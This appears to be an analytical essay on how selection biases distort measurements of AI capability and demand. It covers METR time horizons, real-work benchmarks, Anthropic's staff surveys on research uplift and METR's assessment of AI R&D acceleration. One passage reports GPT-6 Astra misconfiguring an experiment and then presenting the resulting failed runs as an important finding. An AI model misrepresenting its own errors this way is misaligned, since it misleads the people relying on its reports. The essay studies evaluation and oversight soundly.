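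The long tasks are missing largely because it is expensive to time people doing them, regardless of whether anyone wants such work done. METR pays at least $50 an hour, so one person's attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Lee also doubts that many experienced programmers could take that much time off work.

Selection also affects the human completion times. When people give up on a hard task, METR has no completion time for them, so the average includes only those who succeeded. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that taking failed attempts into account raises the models' time horizons by 28 to 47 percent but hardly changes how quickly those horizons double.

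Changing the tasks can also alter the trend. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that its revised suite shortened the estimated doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89, which raises the implied growth over a year from roughly tenfold to seventeenfold. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty and calls this a natural consequence of updating the task pool without rigid selection criteria.

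### Which long tasks a suite can hold

METR published a new version on 20 November 2026, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update includes much longer tasks, and METR estimated how long they would take people. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) passes on a report that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that time horizons are doubling every 3.6 months.

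A suite can include very long tasks with little grading effort if a computer can check the result. In MirrorCode, a test by Epoch AI and METR, an agent has to recreate a complex program in another programming language without seeing the original code. The original program is the standard for judging the copy. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that agents can complete MirrorCode tasks that would take people weeks, and that they do best where progress is easy to verify and much worse where they need strategic judgement. If a suite grows mainly by adding tasks like MirrorCode's, its tasks will get longer but still be the kind that models already do well.

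METR's November update also includes tasks that require judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These tasks leave plenty of room for models to improve, but people have to grade the answers and may disagree.

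Some alternatives to timing people on tasks would stop measuring AI capability in hours. One contributor to the discussion of *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* thinks METR may soon be able to tell whether AI makes people ten times more productive, but not whether a model's time horizon exceeds 200 hours.

### Work that people already paid for

Test designers can avoid fitting a suite to current models by starting with work that people wanted before AI could do it. The Remote Labor Index uses real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains that human evaluators compare each AI result with a paid professional's work. The score is the share of projects in which the AI's work is at least as good.

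The best agent scored 2.5 percent when the index came out in October 2025. Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8 percent, about double Opus 4.8's 8.3 percent. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports 41.3 percent for Fable 5.2 and about 21 percent each for Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

Around the time the index came out, frontier models were passing over 80 percent of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of fixing reported problems in open-source code. Someone relying on that test could have concluded that models were close to good enough, when they could do almost none of the freelance work in the index. Part of the gap between the two results reflects the difference between programming and fields such as animation, so it doesn't measure selection bias alone. Still, the index could show large differences between later models, which a nearly saturated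 test can't.

The index is also selective, because it includes only projects that clients could describe to an outsider and judge by the finished product. That rules out most work that depends on knowing a company and its people. The index also leaves out anything that was too expensive to commission from a person, so its projects are old tasks in METR's terms.

Epoch AI tested models on tasks from its own work. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the October round tested six models on 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Graders applied the criteria an employee's work would have to meet. The best two models met 65 percent of them on average, but Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) stress in *We tried to automate Epoch* that this is still a failure, because a manager would reject or revise every one of those results.

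*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models tested in November met the employee standard on any task. On these real-work tasks, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent and Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results.

Selection in this test can make models look worse than they are. Before the October results, Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. If a test drops each task once a model can do it, models will fail all the remaining tasks, however much they improve. With the chart task included, the best model would have passed perhaps one task in twelve instead of none. Eleven tasks from one AI research organisation also can't represent office work in general.

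The same thing could happen to future samples of freelance work. If clients stop hiring people for simple logos because AI can make them, a sample of projects from 2027 will be harder than one from 2025. The Remote Labor Index avoids this as long as it keeps its original projects, but those will gradually become a worse guide to what clients want.

Some test builders deliberately choose work that needs strong models. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) drew the 206 tasks in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* from fields where they expect frontier models to matter most, including chip design and quantitative trading. They left out fields such as government and real estate, and note that many tasks already can't justify the cost of Fable 5.2. This is a reasonable way to compare the best models, but a low score on GDPx would not show that the average office needs a better model.

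### How clean tasks flatter models

Tests that a computer can grade may overstate what models can do in real work. METR acknowledges that its tasks are much cleaner than most jobs, which involve other people and have no automatic measure of success. emptysqua.re's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* summarises 16 features of messy tasks that METR studied, including irreversible mistakes and resources that run out. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance fell substantially when it judged the work as a whole instead of using automatic tests.

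In one of Epoch AI's tasks, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set their token budget too low, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then reported those failures as an important finding about the models. An automatic grader that checked only whether the experiment ran and produced a report could have passed this work.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tries to measure the overstatement using OpenAI's and Google's figures on their internal use of AI. At an 80 percent success rate, METR's trend implies time horizons 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

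These ratios probably exaggerate how much worse models are at real work. The METR figures in the comparison are extrapolated from other benchmark scores, not measured directly. METR also times people who are new to a project, while a company's staff already know their own projects. If staff would finish the same work four times as fast, that alone would reduce the ratio of 33 to about 8. A factor of 8 would still be a large error in predicting when companies could hand a month-long project to a model.

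A forecaster who relies on clean tasks may expect companies to give AI more autonomy, and sooner, than its performance on real work would justify. The same tasks can also make current models look closer to good enough than they are, since a model that passes a clean version of a job may fail the real one.

### What a score leaves out

Even a perfectly realistic suite measures only ability. To judge how much capability people need, we also have to know what work they want done. If *w*(*t*) is the share of wanted tasks that take a person time *t*, then

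$$\text{coverage} = \sum_t w(t)\,P(t)$$

METR's suite helps estimate *P*(*t*), at least for software tasks, but provides no information about *w*(*t*). Suppose one model has a time horizon of 16 hours and another has 64 hours, and β is 1 for both. On one-hour tasks, the first succeeds 94 percent of the time and the second 98 percent. On 40-hour tasks, the rates are 29 and 62 percent. The stronger model therefore adds little if people mostly want help with one-hour tasks, and a great deal if they mostly want help with 40-hour ones.

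The Remote Labor Index comes closer to measuring need because clients paid for every project in it, but it can't show what they would commission at AI prices.

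## Staff surveys behind safety decisions

A developer whose tests no longer distinguish between its models can still survey employees who work with them every day. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field. Most of Anthropic's autonomy tests were saturated, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* describes the survey and explains why METR found it inadequate.

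### Sixteen answers about Opus 4.6

Anthropic asked whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher at the company within three months, given modest improvements to its tools and supporting software. Anthropic used AI research as an early proxy for other fields because it thought a model would probably automate AI research before it could automate dangerous work in fields such as biology. METR thought this was probably right but wanted an explicit argument for it.

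Eleven of the 16 participants gave the lowest available answer, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Anthropic then questioned only the five who had answered differently. It concluded that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection. It reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, but one of the five never directly answered the question. In its original review, METR objected that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no. METR left this objection out of an updated review because it expected Anthropic to correct the report.

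METR still agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and months of public use without a credible report that the model was automating a dangerous field. It also drew on private evidence from Anthropic, including examples of the model's mistakes. But METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the original report. A developer deciding whether to release a new model doesn't yet have months of public use to go on, so the survey was weakest as evidence when Anthropic was making that decision and most needed it.

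### Selection and framing

The survey's answer choices were too coarse, and a larger sample would not have fixed that. If all 16 employees had put the chance at 45 percent, Anthropic would have recorded the same unanimous "unlikely" as if they had all put it at 1 percent. METR recommends adding an answer such as "very unlikely", meaning under 1 percent, or letting people give any percentage.

The wording may also have encouraged low answers, because it showed employees what was at stake and hinted at what their employer expected. The survey's title mentioned ASL-4, a level in Anthropic's safety policy that calls for stricter safeguards, and employees read in the first line that their answers would help rule that level out or in. The main question appeared in a table about abilities of an entry-level researcher "that we don't expect to see" in the model within three months. METR considered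 the wording a minor problem and the coarse answers a significant one.

The selection problems lie in whose answers Anthropic collected and which answers it checked. METR asked for a larger sample and for details of how long participants had used the model and what access they had. Five of 16 is 31 percent, but with so few people, the share among all similar staff could plausibly be from 14 to 56 percent.

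Questioning only the five was another kind of selection. Suppose 100 people take such a survey and 20 of them think the model will probably meet the threshold. A tenth of those 20 and a tenth of the other 80 misread the question and give the opposite answer. Anthropic would see 26 high answers, 18 sincere and eight mistaken. If it questioned only those 26 people and corrected the eight mistakes, it would be left with 18, because it would miss the two people who gave a low answer by mistake. That is close to the true figure of 20, and closer than 26. The error is larger if the questioning also changes minds. If a third of the 18 back down when a colleague asks whether they are sure, only 12 remain.

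In the example, most of the people Anthropic questions again keep their answer. In the real survey, four of the five changed theirs, and the fifth never gave a direct answer. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed them hard, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. If the question was that confusing, some of the eleven people who answered "unlikely" may also have misread it, and Anthropic should have checked with them.

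### Judging tools that nobody has built

Even in a large survey with neutral wording, employees would have found it hard to estimate what Opus 4.6 could do with tools that did not exist yet. METR was especially sceptical of such estimates from people who had spent little time with the model, partly because developers in METR's experiments had misjudged how much AI was helping them with work they had just done.

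More experience with a model might not solve this. Someone who uses a model every day learns which tasks to give it, how to divide them up and what to check, but only within the current way of working. The puzzle experiments that von Hippel cites suggest that people who know one way of doing something can find it harder to think of another. A researcher who has always checked an agent's experiments by hand may assume the checking is unavoidable, when a better testing tool could remove most of it.

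Anthropic's workplace shows how closely staff can fit their work to the models they have. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, report that by August, interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour employees worked. Reading everything their agents produced would take even non-technical staff half the working week. Employees have responded by building tools to monitor the agents. Employees' attention now limits how much the agents can contribute, so they can easily see that an agent still needs a person. They have more difficulty judging how much of that need would remain after three months of better tools.

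However, the people who build these tools probably know more than anyone else about what the next ones will do. They may also be too optimistic, since an engineer with a half-finished tool can easily believe it will work next month. Adaptation to current models is therefore a reason to distrust the survey's answers, but it does not show that they were too low. METR's later evidence suggests that the majority was right about Opus 4.6.

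The standard of comparison can also change. Wilmers and colleagues found that junior roles make up a smaller share of Anthropic's technical hiring than before, and that hiring managers put more weight on autonomy and judgement. If Claude takes over the routine parts of an entry-level job, the people still in that job will do the parts Claude does badly. A model could then improve for years without becoming a drop-in replacement for the junior staff employed at the time.

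Replacing a researcher may also be the wrong threshold. METR points out that if AI ran all the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the direction of research, progress could speed up enormously before AI fully replaced anyone. To detect such a speed-up, Anthropic would have to ask how much faster its staff are working.

### The fourfold claim

In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported that technical staff estimated their productivity uplift at about four times. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* compares this with a median of two for Opus 4.6. Anthropic also repeated its question about whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher, this time asking 18 people. One thought Mythos Preview already could, and four gave it an even chance of doing so within three months. The Decoder reports that a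 March survey of 130 employees found a median uplift of four times, and that Anthropic thinks the true figure is somewhat lower.

Such figures depend on whom a company asks. An earlier system card, which the forum user wunan discusses, gave a median of two and a mean above three for power users. When Anthropic asked a less selectively chosen group about the newer Opus 4.6, the median was again two but the mean was only about 2.5. Individual estimates ranged from 1.3 to 8.

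Ryan Greenblatt disputed the fourfold figure in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. His main complaint was that nobody outside Anthropic knew what the company had asked its staff or how long they had spent answering. He distinguishes several things that "productivity uplift" could mean:

| Kind of uplift | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Serial labour acceleration | How many times faster everyone would have to work, without AI, to be as useful as they are now with it |
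| Parallel labour acceleration | How many times larger the company would have to be, with similar staff and no AI, to do as well |
| Current work acceleration | How many times longer last week's work would have taken without AI |
| Share of work done by AI | What part of the output AI produces, such as the share of lines of code |

A company could get very different figures in the same week for serial acceleration, parallel acceleration and the share of work done by AI. Serial acceleration (one person working ten times as fast) is worth more than parallel acceleration of the same size (ten people working side by side), because people working in parallel get in each other's way. The share of work is the hardest to interpret. AI writing 90 percent of a company's code doesn't necessarily make each programmer ten times as productive, because much of a programmer's time may have gone into deciding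 what to write.

Current work acceleration corresponds to what METR calls uplift on new tasks, which is an upper bound on uplift in value. If AI makes pull requests seven times faster for the engineer in METR's example, who writes documents and pull requests, uplift on new tasks is 4, but uplift in value is about 2.6 and uplift on old tasks is 1.75. An Anthropic employee could truthfully report a fourfold gain on last week's work while producing much less than four times the value. A commenter on Redwood Research's blog makes the related objection that current work acceleration and the share of work both ignore how AI changes what a company does.

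Greenblatt's own guess for serial labour acceleration with Mythos Preview was about 1.55, or 1.75 for research engineering alone. In *My picture of the present in AI*, written before the model's announcement, he had put the engineering figure at about 1.6, up from 1.4 at the start of the year. He attributed part of the rise to people switching to tasks where AI helps more. These are an outsider's low-confidence guesses, so they can't show that Anthropic's staff were wrong, but they do show how much answers can differ when nobody has defined the question.

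### Why the definition matters for safety

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for research that AI has made dramatically faster, which it puts at roughly twice the earlier rate of progress. Greenblatt's post for Redwood Research gives a simple model of how staff productivity affects that rate. If *L* is serial labour acceleration and the company has no extra computing power for experiments, AI progress speeds up by a factor of

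$$\tfrac{2}{3}\,L^{0.55} + \tfrac{1}{3}$$

The exponent is below 1 because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, so doubling their speed less than doubles what they discover. The last term accounts for the about one third of progress that comes from bigger training runs, which faster researchers do not affect.

Progress is about 1.75 times as fast with *L* at 4, close to Anthropic's threshold, and only about 1.2 times as fast with *L* at 1.55. For progress to be twice as fast, *L* must be about 5.3. The exponent is uncertain, and Greenblatt considers values from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible. Over that range, a fourfold gain could make progress anywhere from 1.3 to 2.1 times as fast.

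Anthropic, by contrast, estimated that doubling the rate of progress would take about a fortyfold uplift, roughly ten times what it had observed. In Greenblatt's model, even a thirtyfold uplift would make progress almost five times as fast. He was willing to accept Anthropic's estimate if the survey mostly captured a general impression, but then the observed fourfold figure would be little help in judging how close the company was to its threshold.

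He suggests surveying employees who understand the different kinds of uplift and are interested in AI forecasting, and says he cares more about their views than about an unbiased sample. This would reduce misunderstandings but could introduce a new selection bias, since people who enjoy forecasting AI may share assumptions about how fast it is progressing. He would also like a third party to run the surveys. An outside organisation would have less reason to want a particular answer and could ask several companies the same questions.

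### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time people at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that they also reviewed employee surveys. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR relies on donations and takes no payment from the companies it evaluates, though those companies do give it access and free tokens.

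METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. Its main public evidence was a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score:

| Analysis | Rate of improvement since October 2025, compared with before |
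|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from other developers | 1.4 times |

METR gives two possible reasons for the lower figure in the last row. The index may have scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

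METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration by October 2026, although other factors probably had a large influence in late 2025. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, but researchers described early signs that it might soon.

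The result depends partly on which models are included. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone can be read as showing one jump at Mythos Preview and otherwise no change in pace. Including unreleased models makes a lasting acceleration look more likely. People outside Anthropic see only what it chooses to release, so they may underestimate its progress however carefully they study public models. They could also overestimate the acceleration if Anthropic improved unusually slowly before late 2025, because the later change would look larger than it was.

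METR's evidence was also selective. Anthropic could decline its requests, and METR neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on much of the case, including how much of the acceleration is due to AI.

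*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an interview that gives an example of latent demand. A researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they try far more ideas. A log of that researcher's earlier work would have shown only the experiments that seemed worth a day or two. Another employee thought hiring was probably the biggest reason for the acceleration, so staff disagreed about how much of it to credit to AI.

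### Twelve times faster

Anthropic also ran informal polls on its internal Slack, where employees voted with emoji. According to Brinsa, employees estimated on average in October that Anthropic's strongest internal model sped up their work roughly twelvefold. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Colleagues can normally see who has reacted to a Slack message, and someone who has gained little from a new model may not bother to vote.

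Even so, the staff's figure of 12 may not be absurd, because Cotra (2026) reaches a similar one in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She starts from METR's estimate that overall progress has doubled. Larger training runs account for part of progress, so she reasons that improvements in algorithms must have sped up by two to three times. If research depends equally on labour and on computing power for experiments, labour must have sped up by the square of that, or four to nine times. New ideas also get harder to find as research speeds up, so she suggests that the labour gain needed by now may be about ten times.

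The agreement is weaker than it looks because the answer depends heavily on the assumptions. If AI is responsible for 80 percent of a doubling, progress is 1.8 times as fast. In Greenblatt's model, which leaves out the growing difficulty of finding ideas, that would require a labour acceleration of only about 4. With METR's lower and upper figures of 1.3 and 3 for overall progress, the model gives labour accelerations of about 1.7 and 9. METR's assessment is therefore compatible with staff either greatly overestimating their own gains or being roughly right.

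It fits some of the sceptics' forecasts less well. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected AI progress to speed up by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. His guess of 1.55 for staff productivity with Mythos Preview could still have been right, since Anthropic had stronger models by October. But a forecaster who discounted the staff's claims in April and assumed little would change would have been badly wrong within six months.

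The assessment also let METR compare what Anthropic had published with what it believed privately. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of 2. Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

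METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Cotra thinks that Anthropic has now crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration too, while Anthropic's filing to go public said only that the company "may imminently meet" that threshold. Like the lowest answer in the February survey, the public wording in August did not distinguish a factor of 1.97 from a factor of 1.1, since both are below 2. A reader preparing for the next model would want to know which one Anthropic meant.

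## How forecasters and evaluators can correct the estimate

The errors in usage records, surveys, experiments and test suites don't all bias estimates in the same direction, so no single factor can correct every estimate. A forecaster has to first decide exactly what to estimate, then work out how cases got into the data, reweight the kinds of work that people sometimes give to AI, collect new data on the kinds they never give it, and report a range with the assumptions behind it.

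### Deciding what to estimate

The forecaster first has to decide whether to estimate the capability people's work requires, the autonomy people want to give AI, or the autonomy they would still give an untrusted model. Good evidence about one of these may be nearly useless for estimating the others.

The forecaster also has to choose a success rate. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents finish 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. Yet Naam's ratios imply that at an 80 percent success rate, the same company's agents can handle only tasks that take a person about 12 minutes. Both figures can be right, because success falls gradually as tasks get longer. A user who can discard failed attempts might hand over an afternoon's work, but might hand over very little if four results in five had to be right.

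It also matters whether a person is helping. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, more than half of the agents' successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. Those successes don't show what the agents can do alone. The kind of work matters too. The agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference (running trained models), so an average over all research tasks would not describe their performance on either kind.

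### Working out how cases got in

For each dataset, the forecaster can ask who chose the people, who chose the tasks, who judged the results and what would have excluded a case. METR's transcript study is good practice because METR describes its weaknesses in detail. The study covers 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of METR's technical staff in January 2026. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each day's work without AI, and METR divided that by the time the staff member spent. The resulting time savings ranged from about 1.5x to 13x, which METR treats as a soft upper bound on uplift.

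The staff chose the tasks and mostly brought work they expected AI to do well. On the 34 estimates METR checked, the judge usually gave longer times than people did. It also tended to count a session as a success if the user left without complaining. All of this makes current AI look better than it is.

METR told the judge to give no credit for work that a user requested and then dropped. That rule is right for measuring time saved, but a forecaster interested in latent demand would look at the dropped requests first, because some of them are work the model couldn't do.

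In the study, the person with the largest savings ran an average of at least 2.3 main agents at once, while the others ran between 1.05 and 1.52. METR's earlier experiments may have left little room for any benefit from running agents in parallel, because METR had asked developers to work on one task at a time.

### Reweighting, and when to stop

Weighting works for tasks that people sometimes attempt, like the medium ones in the hundred-task example, but it can leave the result resting on very few cases. Statisticians measure this with the effective sample size:

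$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

where *w* is the weight of each case. Suppose a log has 95 routine tasks with a weight of 1 and five hard ones with a weight of 20. The effective sample size is about 18, so the hundred cases are worth no more than 18 equally weighted ones. A forecaster who sees a number like that should collect more hard cases before refining the weights.

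Even with plenty of cases, users may have given the model the hard tasks it was most likely to do well. A quick check is to give it a few similar tasks, chosen at random from those people did by hand. If it does much worse on these than on the tasks users gave it, the weighted estimate of coverage is still too high. If nobody has tried the model on a kind of work, the forecaster needs new data.

### New data on work nobody hands over

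| Source | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Logs of refused, abandoned and withheld tasks | Work people thought of giving to AI, and why they didn't | Work nobody thought of giving to AI |
| Work that exists without AI | How much existing work a model can't do | Work too expensive to do at all |
| Lead users | Needs that others may have later | How many others will have them |
| Human experts standing in for a model | What people ask for when capability isn't the limit | How people treat a real machine |
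| Early trials of unreleased models | How people use an actual improvement | Uses that take months to find |
| Pay for working without AI | The value of current AI on withheld tasks | Work current AI can't do |

A log of missing tasks is probably the easiest of these to set up. An employer could pick ten employees a week and ask each what they last did without AI and why. The reason matters as much as the task. Expecting the model to fail is evidence of a need for more capability, but enjoying the work, or needing longer to explain it than to do it, is not. An employee who thought the model could do the task but didn't want to give it access to the payroll lacks trust in the model. A log that lumps these reasons together will exaggerate the demand for better models.

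Timesheets, invoices and old contracts are better for work that people never considered giving to AI. A researcher can draw projects at random in proportion to the hours they took, give a current model the same starting material, and have the people who commissioned the work judge the results without knowing whether a person or the model produced them. The records also show how long each project took, which would otherwise be expensive to find out. Two human attempts at each of fifty 32-hour tasks, for example, would take 3,200 hours of skilled work. METR (2026) notes that most benchmarks of AI research report either no human baseline or one only at 8 or 40 hours. But timesheets contain only old tasks, in METR's sense.

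One way to learn about work that nobody does today is to study lead users, in von Hippel's sense. Researchers at AI companies are obvious candidates. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its researchers use coding agents throughout the day, often several at once, and that their use is growing faster than that of other teams at the company. Udinmwen puts the heaviest spending at up to $23,000 a day. But Fortune (2026) reports that only a few users seem comfortable working out how to use many agents, while most use them sparingly and hesitantly.

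It is hard to know whether other users will follow. OpenAI's researchers understand agents unusually well, do work that suits agents, and presumably don't pay for them out of their own pockets. eWeek also points out that agents running for 3.1 times as long need not produce 3.1 times as much science. Lead users can therefore suggest what to ask other people about, but not how large the market will be. Forecasters could list what the heaviest users did with AI a year ago and count how many of those uses ordinary users have since taken up. If a quarter have spread, that fraction is at least a starting point for estimating how many of this year's uses will spread.

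A more direct method is to have experts play the part of the future model, which designers call a Wizard of Oz test. Employees send requests through what looks like an ordinary agent, and the experts do the work. This avoids von Hippel's objection to asking people what they want, because nobody has to imagine a better model. The researchers should charge each request to the employee's budget at the future model's expected price, or employees will ask for far too much.

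The method is slow and expensive. An expert could take a week to finish a request that a model might finish in an hour, so some employees will stop asking. Twenty employees who each request ten hours of expert work a week would use 800 hours in four weeks. Employees who work out that a person is doing the work may also trust it more than they would a machine's, or be embarrassed to send dull tasks.

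The same test could measure how much autonomy people give a system they have reason to distrust, which almost no current evidence covers. The researchers could tell a random half of the employees that the developer can't rule out the system acting against the developer's intentions, then compare what the two halves let it do. The employees would have to believe the warning, so the researchers would need to clear the deception with an ethics board beforehand and explain it afterwards. Even a small study would provide more evidence on this question than another survey about accuracy.

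### Cheaper ways to measure uplift

Early trials of unreleased models avoid the problem that human experts are slow. An employer could give the new model to a random half of its staff, leave the rest with the old one, and ask both groups to start with tasks from the log of missing work. Nobody has to give up AI, so people have much less reason to refuse or to withhold tasks. The trial has to last long enough for people to form new habits, and the first three days of Fable 5 were too short for that.

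Comparing successive models is also cheap. If fifty tasks each take a person an hour with AI, testing each new model takes only fifty paid hours. But the organisers choose the tasks, and they will be tempted to choose clear, easily graded ones, which developers also train for. The results could then overstate the progress people see in their own work. Adding a group in which the model works alone would show whether the person still contributes anything. If not, the model may already be ready for more autonomy on those tasks.

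Paying people to work without AI costs more, but the payments can also help measure how much they value AI. A researcher can ask a developer for the lowest sum they would accept to do a certain task by hand, then draw a price at random. If the price is above that sum, the developer does the task by hand and receives the price. Otherwise, they use AI and receive no payment. The developer does best by answering honestly, because the answer affects only whether they get the deal, not how much it pays. If a developer asks for $900, the researcher learns how much they value AI for a task that would otherwise have been left out of the experiment.

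Such payments correct the estimate of what current AI is worth, not of how much people need a better model.

### Rating the work instead of the model

All of these methods record how people or models behave now, and some go out of date with each release. In an August 2026 proposal, *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues try to describe the work without mentioning current AI. They argue that workers may be poor judges of what an AI system can do but are good judges of what their own work requires, so they ask what an activity demands of anyone who does it, human or machine.

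The study began with 18 basic abilities, including planning, working memory, language and understanding other people's minds. In a questionnaire, 410 employees in six broad areas of work chose the five activities most important to their jobs. For each activity, they designed a "robot helper" by picking the five abilities it would need most and dividing 100 points among them. Planning, language and several kinds of memory got the most points for nearly every activity.

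Separately, Prunty and colleagues estimated the abilities of six AI systems. Two language models rated how much of each ability 19,535 questions from existing benchmarks required, on a scale from 0 to 5. The researchers dropped two abilities on which the raters disagreed and merged the rest into eight groups. They then inferred each system's level in each group from the questions it got right. An activity's suitability for a system is a weighted average:

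$$\log S = \sum_k w_k \log \theta_k$$

Here $\theta_k$ is the system's level of ability *k* and $w_k$ is the share of points workers gave to that ability. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked as the most suitable system for all 18 activities, mostly because it was better at planning and combining information.

The main limitation, which Prunty and colleagues state, is that the points measure how *important* an ability is, not how much of it the work demands. Planning a team lunch and planning a hospital's move might both get 60 points for planning and 40 for language. A system would then get the same score for both. The scores can rank systems, but they don't show the level at which a system becomes good enough, which is needed to answer this question.

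The proposed remedy is to rate workplace tasks on the same 0-to-5 scale as the benchmark questions. Forecasters could then estimate how much of the work people want done requires more planning than any current model can do. When a new model comes out, they would only need to update the estimate of what models can do. Until someone rates workplace tasks this way, the existing ratings are best used to decide which kinds of work to sample.

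Selection also affects the tests. No question reached level 5 on any merged ability and few reached level 4, because the questions came from existing benchmarks. The researchers also tested the systems without the tools that working agents have. The ratings, like timesheets, cover only old tasks, and they describe how people do the work, while a machine might get the same result in another way.

### What past forecasts got wrong

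A forecaster can also check whether earlier forecasts were too low. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts in October. In the table below, FrontierMath tests hard mathematics and LiveCodeBench Pro tests difficult programming. Superforecasters are people with excellent records at predicting world events.

| Forecast | Predicted | Outcome |
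|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 (Todd) | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score, end of 2026 (Todd) | 23% | 53% by end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours | Reached by April 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 4% | 5.7% |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue, end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

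Not every forecast was too low. Todd's forecast of $225 billion in revenue for frontier companies by the end of 2026 may prove too high. Todd and most other forecasters also correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now.

It is tempting to read the revenue figures as proof that forecasters underestimate latent demand. But revenue can beat a forecast because models improved faster than expected, even if the forecaster judged demand at each level of capability perfectly. Write *c* for actual capability and $\hat c$ for the capability the forecaster expected. Let $D(c)$ be actual revenue and $\hat D$ the revenue the forecaster would expect at a given capability. Then

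$$\frac{\text{actual revenue}}{\text{forecast revenue}} = \frac{\hat D(c)}{\hat D(\hat c)} \times \frac{D(c)}{\hat D(c)}$$

The first factor comes from misjudging capability and the second from misjudging demand. Suppose someone forecasts revenue of $90 billion, but says in advance that it would be $120 billion if models turned out much better than expected. Models do turn out much better, and revenue is $108 billion. The $90 billion forecast was 17 percent too low because the forecaster underestimated capability, even though they overestimated demand for models that capable.

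Calculating the two factors requires the $120 billion figure, which forecasters rarely write down. To produce it, they would have to make conditional forecasts, of the form "if models can do this by then, revenue will be that". *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but lists conditional questions among the remaining challenges. People should therefore still make these forecasts themselves, and score only those whose condition came true.

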